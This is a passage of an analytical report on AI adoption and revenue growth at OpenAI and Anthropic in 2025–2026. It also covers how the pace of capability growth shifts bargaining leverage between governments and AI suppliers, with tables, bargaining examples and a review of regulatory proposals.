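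These differences affect the level of adoption more than the trend, so a growth rate from one survey with unchanged wording is still useful, though it may not match the rate from another survey. If large firms adopt first, for example, the share weighted by employees will rise and flatten earlier than the unweighted share of firms.

### Weekly users of ChatGPT

ChatGPT has the longest series of user numbers. The early counts appear on techyes.pages.dev and in Fortune (2025), and the later ones in The Keyword and in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*.

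| Period | Weekly users | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million | About 140% |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 million to 400 million | About 300% |
| February to October 2025 | 400 million to 800 million | About 180% |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | About 35% |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to almost 1 billion | Under 30% |

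ChatGPT's audience briefly grew faster than exponentially around the end of 2024, when its growth rate rose. That rate has fallen in every period since.

A careless estimate could have made the acceleration look much greater. In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that something like 10% of the world used the company's systems a lot. Fortune converted this to about 800 million users, twice the count from two months earlier. OpenAI did not report 800 million weekly users until October.

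A logistic curve through ChatGPT's user counts for February 2025, October 2025 and July 2026 levels off at just over one billion. That is far below the world's population of about eight billion, so ChatGPT is either close to its own limit or losing new users to rivals. CTV News cites tougher competition as one reason OpenAI reached a billion users later than planned. Total chatbot use may therefore be growing faster than use of ChatGPT.

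Adding up the users of different chatbots would not show whether adoption is growing faster than exponentially, because many people use several chatbots and companies count users differently, for example by week or by month. In August 2024, Meta's assistant had over 400 million monthly users but only 185 million weekly users.

### Anthropic's revenue

Unlike adoption rates, revenue isn't capped at 100%, and Anthropic's has grown far faster than any count of users. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports from the company's securities filing that revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, growing 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025. In these year-over-year comparisons, the growth rate has risen every year.

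Quarterly figures show a different pattern. The table takes the filing's totals from Financial Express, ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the third-quarter results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Subtracting one total from another gives the figures for the missing quarters.

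| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | 2.8 months |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 3.7 months |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 5.3 months |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 2.5 months |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

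The growth rate of Anthropic's revenue fell throughout 2025, rose for two quarters, and then returned almost exactly to its previous level. Revenue therefore grew faster than exponentially for about half a year.

Run-rate revenue, which Anthropic usually calculates by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12, is more up to date. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion on 6 April 2026. It was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

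Before 2026, Anthropic's run-rate had grown about tenfold a year. Compared with that trend extended from $9 billion, the actual run-rate was 1.8 times as high in early April, 1.9 times at the end of July, 1.4 times at the end of September and 1.3 times at the end of October. It grew much faster than the old trend in the first quarter, at roughly the same rate until July, and more slowly since then, so the higher growth rate did not last. October was a strong month, but one month is too little to show a new acceleration.

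### OpenAI and the combined total

OpenAI's revenue has grown much more steadily. Its run-rate was $2 billion at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) gives $6 billion for 2024, $20 billion for the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion for September. The growth rate was therefore roughly constant, at threefold in 2024, 3.3-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of about 3.4-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

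The September figure shows how easily a change in accounting can look like faster growth. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported a run-rate of nearly $70 billion, which implied a rise of about 75% in a month or two from OpenAI's August level of about $40 billion. But according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026), the higher number came from an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. When customers buy through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share. Either method is fine for measuring growth if it is used consistently.

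*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the two companies' figures so that customers who switch from one to the other don't look like growth. The table shows the doubling times that these combined figures imply. Its last row is based on the September run-rates.

| Period | Combined run-rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 7.4 months |
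| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 5.4 months |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 3.4 months |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 4.3 months |
| August and September 2026 | $105 billion to about $120 billion | About 10 months |

The doubling time kept shrinking for a little over two years, but it has lengthened since the spring of 2026. The 2026 rows rely on approximate dates and amounts, and You and Bye warned against taking such short-period calculations literally. But Anthropic's audited-style quarterly figures also show a slowdown, and the slowdown is too large for rounding to explain.

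Statistical tests on earlier data gave little sign of the surge. When Epoch AI fitted trends to Anthropic's run-rate before the surge, it found weak evidence that growth had slowed in July 2025, from tenfold a year to sevenfold. Anthropic was reportedly projecting growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but exceeded that within six months.

### Where the extrapolation breaks down

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $46 billion a year. If it had kept growing by 144% a quarter, it would have passed $40 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2028, which is roughly what Anthropic estimates all the world's knowledge work is worth. One quarter later it would have passed the size of the world economy, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. If the world economy were twice that size, revenue would have passed it less than three months later.

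The slower growth of the third quarter cannot last very long either. At 47% a quarter, revenue would pass the size of the present world economy in 2031. A similar calculation by You and Bye, which assumes that both companies' revenue triples each year, gives about six years. They argue that within that time either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy, and they don't offer the calculation as a forecast.

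This arithmetic proves that growth will slow, but gives little indication of when. Anthropic's revenue run-rate in October was less than 0.1% of world output, so the size of the world economy was far from limiting it. Growth could reach a smaller limit much sooner, such as the amount that companies are willing to spend on writing software.

### How a mix of products can speed up the total

A total's growth rate can rise even when no part's growth rate does. This happens, for example, if one use of AI starts at 100 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year.

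| Year | Older use | Newer use | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 210 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 2.4-fold |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3.6-fold |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 11,600 | 6.4-fold |

The growth rate of the total is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by size, so it moves towards the newer use's rate as that use's share of the total rises. This composition effect is real growth, but once the newer use makes up nearly all of the total, the total grows tenfold a year and its growth rate stops rising.

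Much of the decrease in the doubling time of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue occurred because Anthropic, which was growing faster, became a larger share of the total. OpenAI began 2024 with a run-rate of about $2 billion and Anthropic with about $87 million, according to InterCapital. If OpenAI had grown 3.3-fold every year and Anthropic tenfold, their total would have grown 3.6-fold in 2024, 4.1-fold in 2025 and 5.2-fold in 2026. The total at the start of 2026 would have been $30.5 billion, almost exactly the true figure. But in 2026 the total grew at an annual rate of 7.5-fold up to August, well above the 5.2-fold expected from constant rates, because Anthropic's own growth accelerated.

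The same effect within Anthropic might explain the company's surge, with coding agents the obvious candidate for the fast-growing part. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, had a revenue run-rate of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total run-rate was then between $9 billion and $19 billion, so Claude Code made up between an eighth and a little over a quarter of it.

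That was probably too small. We can check by assuming that the rest of the business kept growing by 48% a quarter, as the whole company did in late 2025, and that agents grew at a faster constant rate. For the two together to match the company's revenue in each of the next two quarters, agents would need to have earned $1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and grown 2.7-fold each quarter. Claude Code was earning only about $0.6 billion a quarter in February. Revenue from other companies' coding tools that run on Claude might fill part of the gap.

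Anthropic's revenue growth rate fell by two-thirds in the third quarter. If every part of a business grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of the total can only rise or stay level, so at least one large part of Anthropic's revenue slowed sharply. The most likely explanation is that demand for coding agents followed its own steep S-curve and had passed the steepest part by the summer of 2026.

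### Intensity of use and falling prices

Most of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers who use much more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Revenue over the preceding 12 months had grown 13-fold. If the ratio holds for the whole business, customers from a year earlier supplied about 70% of the revenue and new ones the rest. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Growth among existing customers also explains how spending could rise so quickly while the share of firms using AI rose by only two or three percentage points.

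One employee can start many agents at once, so use per person has no obvious limit. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, although few firms have as much reason to spend.

Revenue understates the growth in use because prices have fallen sharply. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance has fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents now, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, reports that the cost of one correct answer on a test of graduate-level science has fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

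Such figures can't simply be combined with revenue to estimate the number of tokens. Revenue at the two companies rose about 18-fold between the start of 2025 and September 2026, while Morningstar's price fell 34-fold. Multiplying the two would imply over 600 times as much use, but only if customers had stayed with the old level of performance. Most moved to newer, more expensive models, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Use has certainly grown faster than revenue, but by much less than 600-fold.

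Token counts and spending can support opposite conclusions about whether customers are abandoning the most capable models. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, open-weight models processed 13% of the tokens in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money, which means its models earned at least twice as much per token as the others on average. As measures of AI's overall growth, token counts show how much work customers hand over, while spending is closer to what that work is worth to them.

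Falling prices increase total spending only if use grows enough to more than offset them. After a 90% price cut, customers must use ten times as much to keep spending the same. A Morningstar analyst expects that they would if use kept growing at its present pace. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years.

### What slowed revenue in the summer of 2026

Price cuts account for only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same use but no price cuts or discounts, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

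Anthropic also turned some business away. It estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that the company cut this revenue substantially in the third quarter. Even adding both the $600 million and another 7% to the quarter's revenue would raise growth only to about 62%, less than half the previous quarter's rate.

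A shortage of chips might explain more. An AI company can't sell tokens it lacks the capacity to produce, so its revenue can outgrow its computing capacity only if each chip earns more. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Revenue per dollar of computing therefore rose from about 50 cents to $1.82, before slipping to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

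This ratio can't keep more than tripling every year. Some of the rise may come from more efficient software, and some from using a larger share of the chips for customers instead of research, which can happen only once. When the ratio stops rising, revenue can grow only about as fast as the computing budget. On this account, revenue grew so fast in early 2026 partly because the ratio was rising, and it now has no room left to rise.

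The evidence on whether chips or customers were the main limit is mixed. Anthropic bought computing capacity on short-term contracts at prices well above its long-term ones, which a company with idle chips would have little reason to do. But it also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, which a seller that can't meet demand has no need to do. Competition could explain both, if Anthropic was paying heavily for capacity to avoid losing customers to OpenAI and cheaper Chinese models.

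A few buyers can also change total revenue substantially, so one quarter's growth rate is a poor measure of demand in general. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is well over $1.5 billion each on average. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have been moving work to their own AI tools.

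Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* describes two possibilities for investors. Either Anthropic's revenue resumes its exponential growth, or demand for products like Claude Code is close to saturation. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. It expected a run-rate of $110 billion at the end of 2026, according to someone who attended its presentation to investors. To reach that from October's $81 billion, revenue would have to double every four and a half months, somewhat faster than in the third quarter but half as fast as in the spring.

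### Whether better AI causes faster uptake

Anthropic tells investors that each new version of Claude has increased its sales, and the timing of the surge in revenue growth supports this. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and revenue growth nearly tripled in the following quarter.

They see a precedent in ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its language models were a niche product, and reached a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 its growth slowed to threefold. In both cases, a modest improvement in AI's abilities turned a specialist interest into a product that a great many people would pay for, and growth slowed once those people had signed up.

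Better AI seems to bring in new customers mainly when it crosses a threshold that matters to them, and between thresholds it mostly gives existing customers reasons to use more. If so, steady progress in capability can produce very uneven growth in revenue. METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's models kept improving at their faster pace through the summer of 2026, while the company's revenue growth fell by two-thirds. ChatGPT's audience also grew most slowly when its models were best.

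The share of revenue from recent models is weak evidence that new models increase spending, because customers who replace last year's model with this year's shift their revenue to the new one even if they spend no more. A better test would compare similar customers with and without access to a new model at the same price. The public figures don't allow this comparison, because new models usually arrive with new tools, new prices and a sales campaign.

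You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve or whether all of AI shares one. If the curves are separate, revenue could keep growing quickly as long as AI keeps reaching new capability thresholds, and growth would accelerate if the thresholds came closer together. The next threshold might be agents that can take on large projects, or that do office work as well as they now write code. If there is only one curve, the slowdown of 2026 would be the start of a long decline in growth rates, regardless of what AI labs achieve.

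Revenue also lags behind capability. You and Bye expect that if AI progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for some time as more firms learned to use existing models. This lag makes revenue less useful for forecasting AI research, because strong sales in 2027 could reflect the capabilities of models from 2025.

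## How capability growth changes government leverage over AI suppliers

Governments buy AI like other customers, but they can also regulate, license and even compel the companies that sell it. Leverage is one side's ability to get concessions because the other side would lose more by refusing. That loss depends on each side's outside option, which is what it can fall back on if they reach no agreement. A government that can switch to a nearly equal model loses little by walking away, but one that depends on a single company may have to accept a higher price or the company's limits on how officials use the model.

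### A bargaining example

Suppose a government values the best model at 100 and the next-best at 80, and can get the next-best for free. For simplicity, suppose also that supplying a model costs nothing and that the supplier gets nothing if the talks fail. An agreement then makes the two sides 20 better off in total. If they split that gain equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, the government pays 10 and has a net benefit of 90.

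If the next-best model is worth only 40, an agreement adds 60, so the government pays 30 and keeps 70. The best model hasn't improved, but its supplier now gets 30% of its value instead of 10%.

Now suppose the government can impose a cost of 20 on a supplier that refuses. Refusal leaves the supplier at −20 instead of 0, so if the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the supplier accepts 10 less.

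| Value of the next-best model | Supplier gets, no penalty | Supplier gets, penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 |

In general the supplier gets (G − P + C)/2, where G is the gap in value between its model and the next-best one, P is the penalty for refusal, and C is the government's own loss from imposing the penalty. When the next-best model is worth 40, G is 60, and a penalty of 40 brings the supplier back down to 10. But if the government would lose 30 by carrying out the threat, perhaps because its own agencies could no longer use the model, the supplier still gets 25. The threat also works only if the supplier believes the government would carry it out.

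Suppliers and governments can use their leverage to negotiate terms other than price. A supplier might keep limits on military use, and a government might get access for safety testers.

### Instruments and dependencies

| Source of leverage | Effect on the bargain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | | |
| Rival suppliers | Raise the value of the next-best model | Rivals may insist on the same terms |
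| Open-weight models | Raise it too, and no supplier can withdraw them | They are months behind, and the largest need a lot of hardware |
| Procurement bans | Cost the supplier government business, and sometimes that of contractors | The government gives up the model as well |
| Compulsory powers | Penalise refusal directly | Courts, and the need for skilled staff to cooperate |
| Export and release controls | Cut the supplier off from paying customers | They also hurt the country's own industry |
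| Permits for power and data centres | Slow the supplier's growth | They work slowly, and companies can build elsewhere |
| **Suppliers** | | |
| Unique capability | Widens the gap to the next-best model | Lasts only until a rival catches up |
| Private revenue | Makes a lost government contract easy to bear | Gives release controls more to threaten |
| Customers' dependence | Makes any penalty costly for the government too | Customers can prepare substitutes |
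| Knowledge of unreleased models | Lets the supplier see how the gap will change | Testing and reporting duties |

Growth in private revenue has changed government leverage most quickly. A contract worth $200 million a year would have been about 13% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2025, but only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so cancelling it would no longer be much of a threat. A ban on new releases, however, could endanger most of Anthropic's income within half a year, because the company earns most of its revenue from its newest models. The threat would be weaker if the ban also covered rivals, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

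Knowing about unreleased models affects when each side wants to make a deal. A company that expects its next model to widen the gap from 20 to 60 should prefer a short contract, because it can get 30 instead of 10 at the next renewal. A government that knew this would try to settle the terms for future models now.

A government can also weaken its own bargaining position. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated banning open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would have denied every American buyer, including public agencies, an alternative to closed models.

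### What a lag in months is worth

Many of these outside options are models that trail the best one by some months. If the best model's time horizon doubles every d months, a model that is m months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(m/d). The same formula gives the growth in the best models' time horizon during the m months a government takes to write a rule. The table uses METR's doubling times of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.6 months for late 2026, along with two hypothetical ones.

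| Doubling time | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | 18-month rule-making process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, if growth slowed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 months, if growth sped up again | 2.8 | 8 | 512 |

If officials start drafting a rule when the best models can do 16-hour tasks and finish 18 months later, models would by then be able to do tasks of about 95 hours, assuming that task length doubles every 7 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they would be able to do tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The rule might then address the wrong dangers. A threshold in training compute would also be out of date, since algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. After 18 months, a developer could match the model the officials had in mind with between a fifth and a fifteenth of the compute.

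The shape of growth determines whether this problem gets worse. Under exponential growth, however fast, a follower that stays six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's horizon. A single rise in the growth rate lowers that fraction once, which weakens the government's position. Only faster-than-exponential growth keeps lowering it while the lag in months stays the same. On a logistic curve, the gap eventually closes.

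These factors measure hours of human work, not value to a government. A model with a third of the leading model's time horizon may be just as good for an office that summarises letters, but nearly useless for an agency that defends networks against attackers who have the best model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the outside option that researchers have measured most carefully. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

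Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October figure for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks earlier in the year, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to.

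| Estimate | Lag | Factor in time horizon at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | 2.2 |
| Barry, cyber | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 |
| AISI, cyber | 4–7 months | 2.2–3.8 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 4.7–6.9 |

The last column is rough because METR's doubling time comes mainly from software tasks. Epoch AI's four-month figure also corresponds to 8 points on its index, which is a factor of three at 5 points per doubling, not 2.2.

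Kimi's three-month lag today represents about the same capability gap as a six-month lag did at the old doubling time. Zvi made the same point about the previous Kimi model in *On Kimi K3*. He thought it was probably six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, "but the months are denser now".

Mozilla is more optimistic about open-weight models. It estimates that they lag closed models by 4.4 months but have a doubling time of 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the leading models is much shorter than 5.5 months. If closed models double every 3.6 months, their lead is slowly widening.

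A government may also be able to download a model but not run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. A national government can afford that many, but a city council or small ministry may not be able to. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top one on a general index. The American government may also be unwilling to run Chinese models for sensitive work. Its open-weight fallback would then be Ergo, whose lag is nearly twice as long.

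All of these figures compare publicly available models. If a supplier has a private model three months ahead of its public one, a three-month lag behind the public model is a six-month lag behind the private one.

### Whether faster growth favours suppliers

The case that faster growth moves power to AI companies has five premises:

1. A shorter doubling time turns the same lag into a larger gap in capability.
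2. Followers don't shorten their lag by the same proportion.
3. Governments have important uses for which the larger gap matters.
4. Suppliers lose little by refusing, because private customers provide most of their revenue.
5. Governments can't create new penalties as fast as the gap grows.

The premise about followers is uncertain. Raschka's lags at release have no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Doubling times roughly halved around 2024, so a flat lag means the capability gap widened then. But AISI's results show that the gap in cyber capabilities has narrowed since 2025.

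Governments can also turn to a rival closed model instead of an open-weight one. The newsletter One Useful Thing notes that three American companies make the leading closed models. As long as they compete for government work, the best model available can be only slightly better than the next-best, even if both are far ahead of everything else. That lead would matter much more if all three companies refused the same request.

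Whether the gap between open and closed models matters depends on the task. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes how prices fall sharply once an open-weight model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A government would therefore have plenty of leverage over suppliers of routine services but little over suppliers of the newest capabilities, which its security agencies most want.

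The premise about penalties holds for new laws but not for powers that a government already has. An official can use those in days.

### Whether danger favours governments

The opposing argument starts from the same growth in capability:

1. More capable models can do more harm, for example by finding ways to break into banks or power grids.
2. The greater the possible harm, the higher the costs a government will accept to prevent it.
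3. Governments already have powers that can stop a company quickly.
4. They can use these powers without losing the benefits that they want from AI.

Events in 2026 support the first three. One Useful Thing describes how models suddenly became a real cyber threat and governments responded with improvised policy changes. Government interventions temporarily stopped access to two of the most powerful models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6.

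The fourth is the weakest. A government can order a company not to release a model, but it can't so easily order engineers to build a better one or adapt one to its needs. Harsh treatment might drive away the company's staff and investors, or leave the government's own agencies with a worse model than a rival country has. These risks make C large. Coercion therefore works much better for stopping a company than for getting good service from it.

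A divided government also makes threats against suppliers less believable. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterms and may push for stricter rules, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Because he might veto a new law, suppliers have less reason to fear one than an order he could sign immediately.

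Both arguments can be right, because faster growth widens the gap, G, and danger raises the penalty that a government is willing to impose, P. If G grows from 20 to 60 while P grows from 20 to 80, what the supplier gets falls from 0 to −10, which means it has to provide the model for free and make further concessions worth 10. If P grows only to 40, the supplier gets 10. So capability growth alone doesn't determine who gains, but it makes ordinary purchasing power matter less and coercive power matter more.

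### *Policy on the AI Exponential* and its critics

The best-known proposal for closing the gap in speed between government and AI comes from a supplier, Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He worries that even the latest government actions are at least a year behind. In a year, AI time horizons grow tenfold if they double every 3.6 months, and by a factor of 3.3 if they double every 7 months. Both rates are exponential, so his argument needs growth to be fast but not faster than exponential.

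Amodei accepts that acting early has costs too. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have forced companies to spend most of their effort on the wrong precautions. Anthropic instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

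- Independent testers would check every model above a threshold of computing power for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

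Anthropic's accompanying framework adds revenue and spending thresholds, risk reports every six months, and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At the present doubling time, the best models' time horizons would more than triple between risk reports.

The supplier's proposal would give the government a new power over the supplier itself, but would limit that power to blocking models for four listed risks. This limit would make it harder for the government to threaten a company over something else, such as the terms of a contract. Amodei also argues that neither governments nor companies can safely control powerful AI alone, and wants checks on both.

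David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called such an agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In remarks from August quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win, and that the largest companies would end up controlling their regulator. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Ethan Mollick thought strong open-weight models might make the government question whether to slow its own companies with pre-release reviews.

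Sacks's objection about delay is a good argument against a slow agency but a much weaker one against testing itself. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind, so a three-month wait would use up roughly the whole public lead of American models over Chinese ones, while a two-week test would use up about a seventh of it. Even a long wait would delay only the release, since the company could keep training the model and using it internally.

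Other critics want regulation but distrust its sponsors. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Amodei published a second essay in September proposing to slow AI development, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Rules that keep companies in their current positions do favour the leader, but that is a reason to have others write the tests and thresholds, not to go without them.

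Amodei appealed to Congress again at the start of December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay.

### Mandatory reporting of research acceleration

A government can't judge its alternatives to a supplier without knowing how quickly the supplier's private models are improving. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. It argues, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), that disclosing particular risks and incidents isn't enough, because the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies. Amodei's proposal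 would cover part of this through its tests for automated research.

A legal duty would change who decides what to disclose. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. A regulator could demand the same evidence in confidence, which would protect trade secrets but leave the public and other governments uninformed.

Choosing a measure is difficult. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. That measures an input, and a company could spend four times as much on agents without making progress four times as fast.

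Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity as a more direct measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI well enough, but he has not proposed a number.

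Perplexity can be measured before a model is released, and it saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. But companies split text into different pieces and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A regulator could partly fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring prediction error per character. This measure would still miss gains from reinforcement learning.

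Reports also need to come often enough. When horizons double every 7 months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 between six-monthly reports. If they doubled every 3.6 months, companies would have to report every three months to keep the change about that small. If doubling times keep shrinking, any fixed interval will eventually be too long.

### Home and foreign governments

A supplier's home government holds most of the coercive powers, because it has authority over the company's headquarters, staff and unreleased models, and often over its data centres. A foreign government can fine a supplier or ban it from the local market, but it usually can't order the company to hand over a model or stop training one. A supplier that is short of chips may lose little from a ban, because it can sell the same computing capacity elsewhere.

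Foreign governments also depend on decisions that the supplier doesn't make. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Foreign customers could not have protected themselves from that order by making concessions to Anthropic.

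The risk of losing access lowers a model's value to buyers. Suppose a foreign government values the best model at 100 and a slightly older open-weight model at 80. If a sudden cut-off in the middle of a project would leave it with only 20, a one-in-four chance of that lowers the best model's expected value to 80, and the supplier can no longer charge a premium for it. Reliable access can therefore be worth more to foreign buyers than a few months' lead in capability.

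American policy also affects how good governments' fallback is. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Stricter American chip rules and better defences against copying from closed models could widen the Chinese lag to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At the present doubling time, nine months is a factor of 5.7. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a longer lag would weaken the fallback of every country that relies on them, including American allies.

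A foreign government can make a supplier's refusal or cut-off less damaging by buying from several suppliers and keeping a tested open-weight model ready on its own hardware. In Switzerland, a public consortium has gone further and trained a national model on public supercomputers. None of these measures can match the home government's power to stop a release.

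## Government disputes with AI suppliers in 2026

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline three days after launch. In other disputes that year, governments wanted a supplier to drop its limits on military use, pause sensitive research or answer for a security breach. The American government was much better at stopping a supplier than at making one provide service on terms it rejected. Governments intervened partly because AI was becoming more capable, but the outcomes depended a good deal on law and politics.

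### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

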